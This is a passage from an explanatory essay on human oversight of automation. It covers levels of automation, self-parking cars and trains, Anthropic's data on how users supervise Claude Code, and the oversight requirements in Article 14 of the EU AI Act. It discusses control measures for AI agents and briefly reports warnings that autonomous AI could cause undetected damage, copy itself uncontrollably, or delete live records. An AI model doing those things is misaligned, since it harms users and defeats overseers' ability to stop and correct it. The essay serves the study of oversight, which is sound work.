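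Shneiderman doesn't think more human control is always better. He describes a pump that lets hospital patients give themselves pain medicine by squeezing a trigger. After each dose, the pump won't deliver another for typically 6 to 10 minutes, and it limits the total over several hours. These limits work much like automatic train protection (ATP).

In a later essay, *Ensuring Human Control over AI-Infused Systems*, Shneiderman (2022) uses automated parking as an example of good design because drivers can decide whether to use it. A driver who finds a space too tight, or who enjoys parking, can leave the feature off. This gives her real control over whether the car parks itself, but it does not necessarily mean she can easily correct the car once it has started.

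#### The case for keeping levels

In *Level of Automation Forms a Key Aspect of Autonomy Design* (2018), Endsley replies to critics of levels of automation, arguing that the level is still an important design choice because it affects how well people understand what is happening and how much work they have. Onnasch and colleagues found a trade-off between performance in normal operation and recovery from failures, which gives her argument some support.

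SAE International's definitions describe who does what at each level, and a carmaker can use them without aiming for full automation. SAE International also avoids one of the mistakes Shneiderman criticises, because it does not rank level 4 as better than level 2.

The two sides seem to agree on much. In the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Book Review* (2022), the reviewer welcomes Shneiderman's book and finds many of its points similar to those human factors researchers have made for 40 years. The reviewer reads Shneiderman as wanting the most automation that still allows the highest level of human supervision. The two sides still disagree mostly about whether a single number helps designers or misleads them.

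#### Testing both views on a parking car

When a parking system goes from SAE level 1 to level 2, the driver stops setting the speed and starts watching the car do it. The SAE levels describe this change accurately, and Endsley's research suggests why it could make the driver slower to respond.

A car's level of automation doesn't indicate how well the driver can intervene. The four cars that NHTSA tested all parked at level 2, but they responded to the accelerator in three different ways. An engineer could improve the driver's control in any of these cars without reducing the automation, as Shneiderman argues.

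His two measures also don't show whether a driver can tell in time that she needs to step in. A parking car might give its driver a high degree of control by responding perfectly to the wheel, both pedals and a stop button. But if it brakes only at the last moment, as the Cadillac once did, she still can't tell in time whether to use any of them. Designers therefore need to use the level to tell drivers what their job is, and to test separately whether an ordinary driver can do it in the time available.

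### How people supervise AI agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026) examines how people supervise Claude Code, the company's agent for writing software. The agent normally asks permission before actions such as changing a file, but users can let it proceed without asking.

| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent never has to ask permission | About 20% | More than 40% |
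| Turns in which the user interrupts | About 5% | About 9% |

Experienced users approve fewer of the agent's individual actions but interrupt it more often. Anthropic explains that they stop checking each step in advance and instead watch the work and intervene when necessary. On Feng and colleagues' scale, they move from approver towards observer.

The time that checking takes helps explain the change. Suppose an agent takes 60 actions in ten minutes and asks permission for each one. If the user spends 15 seconds on each request, the checks add 15 minutes and the job takes 25. At 2 seconds each, they add only two minutes, but the user has hardly read the requests. Letting the agent proceed and then reviewing the result properly may be safer than approving 60 requests at a glance, provided that none of the actions does lasting harm.

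The interruptions are weaker evidence of good supervision than they seem. Experienced users may interrupt more because they give the agent harder tasks, or because they have thought of something to add. The figures also leave out the mistakes users missed, just as a count of how often train operators brake would leave out the times they should have braked but didn't.

Between October 2025 and January 2026, the agent's longest one-in-a-thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. Bainbridge's half-hour limit on attention comes from different tasks, but few people are likely to watch a screen closely for that long when the work is usually correct. Anthropic also found that on the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask a question more than twice as often as users interrupted it. These questions should help when the agent detects its own uncertainty, but not when it is confidently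 wrong. Uber's test car in Tempe was similarly late to detect that it needed help.

These figures come from the company that sells the agent and cover mostly software work. Programmers can often run tests and restore an earlier version, so people using agents for other tasks may have good reason to supervise them more closely.

### What EU law requires of human overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include sorting job applications and deciding who gets credit. The article does not apply directly to cars and trains, because the Act leaves them to their own safety laws, but its requirements would be familiar to a railway engineer. As far as is appropriate, the person overseeing a system must be able to:

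- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret that output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse it
- stop the system, with a button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

The Act also generally requires two people to confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as face recognition on street cameras, before anyone acts on it.

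Article 14 was due to apply from August 2026, but a law that took effect in July postponed it. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates for high-risk systems as December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The first applies to the uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and the second to AI built into products that already have to meet EU safety rules.

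A stop button is more useful for some of these systems than others. Halting a program that sorts job applications prevents further mistakes, but does nothing for the applicants it has already rejected. Helping them requires someone to notice that the decision was wrong and have the power to reverse it. Telling overseers that they tend to trust the machine probably helps a little, but a recruiter with an hour to check 400 applications still has only 9 seconds for each.

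### Four conditions for using the model

Trains and parking cars mostly meet four conditions that make human oversight practical. They operate in a bounded setting, such as a railway line or a parking space. They can usually reach a safe state by stopping and waiting. A person watching can often see a mistake as it happens. That person also has enough time to act, or equipment such as automatic train protection (ATP) acts for them.

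Even these vehicles don't meet the conditions in every case. The student operator at Walnut Creek had too little time to save the track workers, and users of Tesla's Summon often couldn't see what the car was about to hit. AI systems vary much more, as these rough judgements suggest.

| Use | Bounded setting | Safe state | Visible mistakes | Enough time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent working on an isolated copy | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
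| Agent with access to email and payments | No | Partly | Partly | Often not |
| Power-grid assistant | Mostly | No | Partly | Sometimes |
| Medical or legal advice | No | Usually | Often not | Usually |
| High-speed trading | Partly | Partly | Often too late | No |

A coding agent working on an isolated copy of a program is the closest to a parking car. It can change only that copy, the user can stop it at any time, and nobody depends on the result until a person accepts it. But its mistakes can be harder to see than a crookedly parked car, because a security flaw may look like ordinary code. If the user gives the same agent access to the live program, it may delete customers' records before anyone reads what it has done.

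Trains and parking cars are a poor model for an agent that sends email and makes payments. Stopping the agent doesn't recall a message it has sent or necessarily recover money it has paid. Gipiškis and colleagues warn that autonomous AI systems could cause damage for long periods before anyone detects it, and that some might copy themselves uncontrollably. An emergency brake works on a train partly because there is only one train to stop, whereas switching off one copy of a program would leave the others running.

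Shneiderman points out that people usually have time to think about medical or legal advice and ask a colleague. But mistakes in such advice are hard to recognise. A driver can see a self-parking car approaching an obstacle, while a patient may find out that a diagnosis was wrong only when the treatment fails. More time helps only if the patient uses it to get evidence independent of the system that made the diagnosis, such as another test.

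Shneiderman describes sudden market crashes in which trading programs caused losses of billions of dollars within minutes, although managers with good records of the trades could often repair the damage. Gipiškis and colleagues add that the interaction of several programs, each working as intended, helped cause a 2010 crash. Someone watching only one of those programs would have seen nothing wrong.

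The Boeing 737 MAX shows how badly oversight can fail when operators can't see what the automation is doing or easily stop it safely. Its MCAS software could push the nose down because of a wrong reading from a single sensor. Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manual or trained pilots to switch it off. Two crashes killed 346 people. An aircraft in flight can't stop and wait, so its pilots needed to understand the system before it failed.

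Designers can sometimes change a system so that it meets more of the conditions. An email agent could hold every message for ten minutes, so that the user has time to stop the agent before the message is sent. A company could give the agent access to one folder instead of a whole network, to limit what its mistakes can affect.

Gipiškis and colleagues list simple rule-based programs among the possible supervisors of AI systems, and these could limit an agent the way ATP limits a train. A bank could block any payment over $100 using a limit the agent cannot change, and the block would work even if nobody was watching. But engineers can write such a rule only for something they can measure, such as the size of a payment. A program cannot easily check whether the payment was a good idea.
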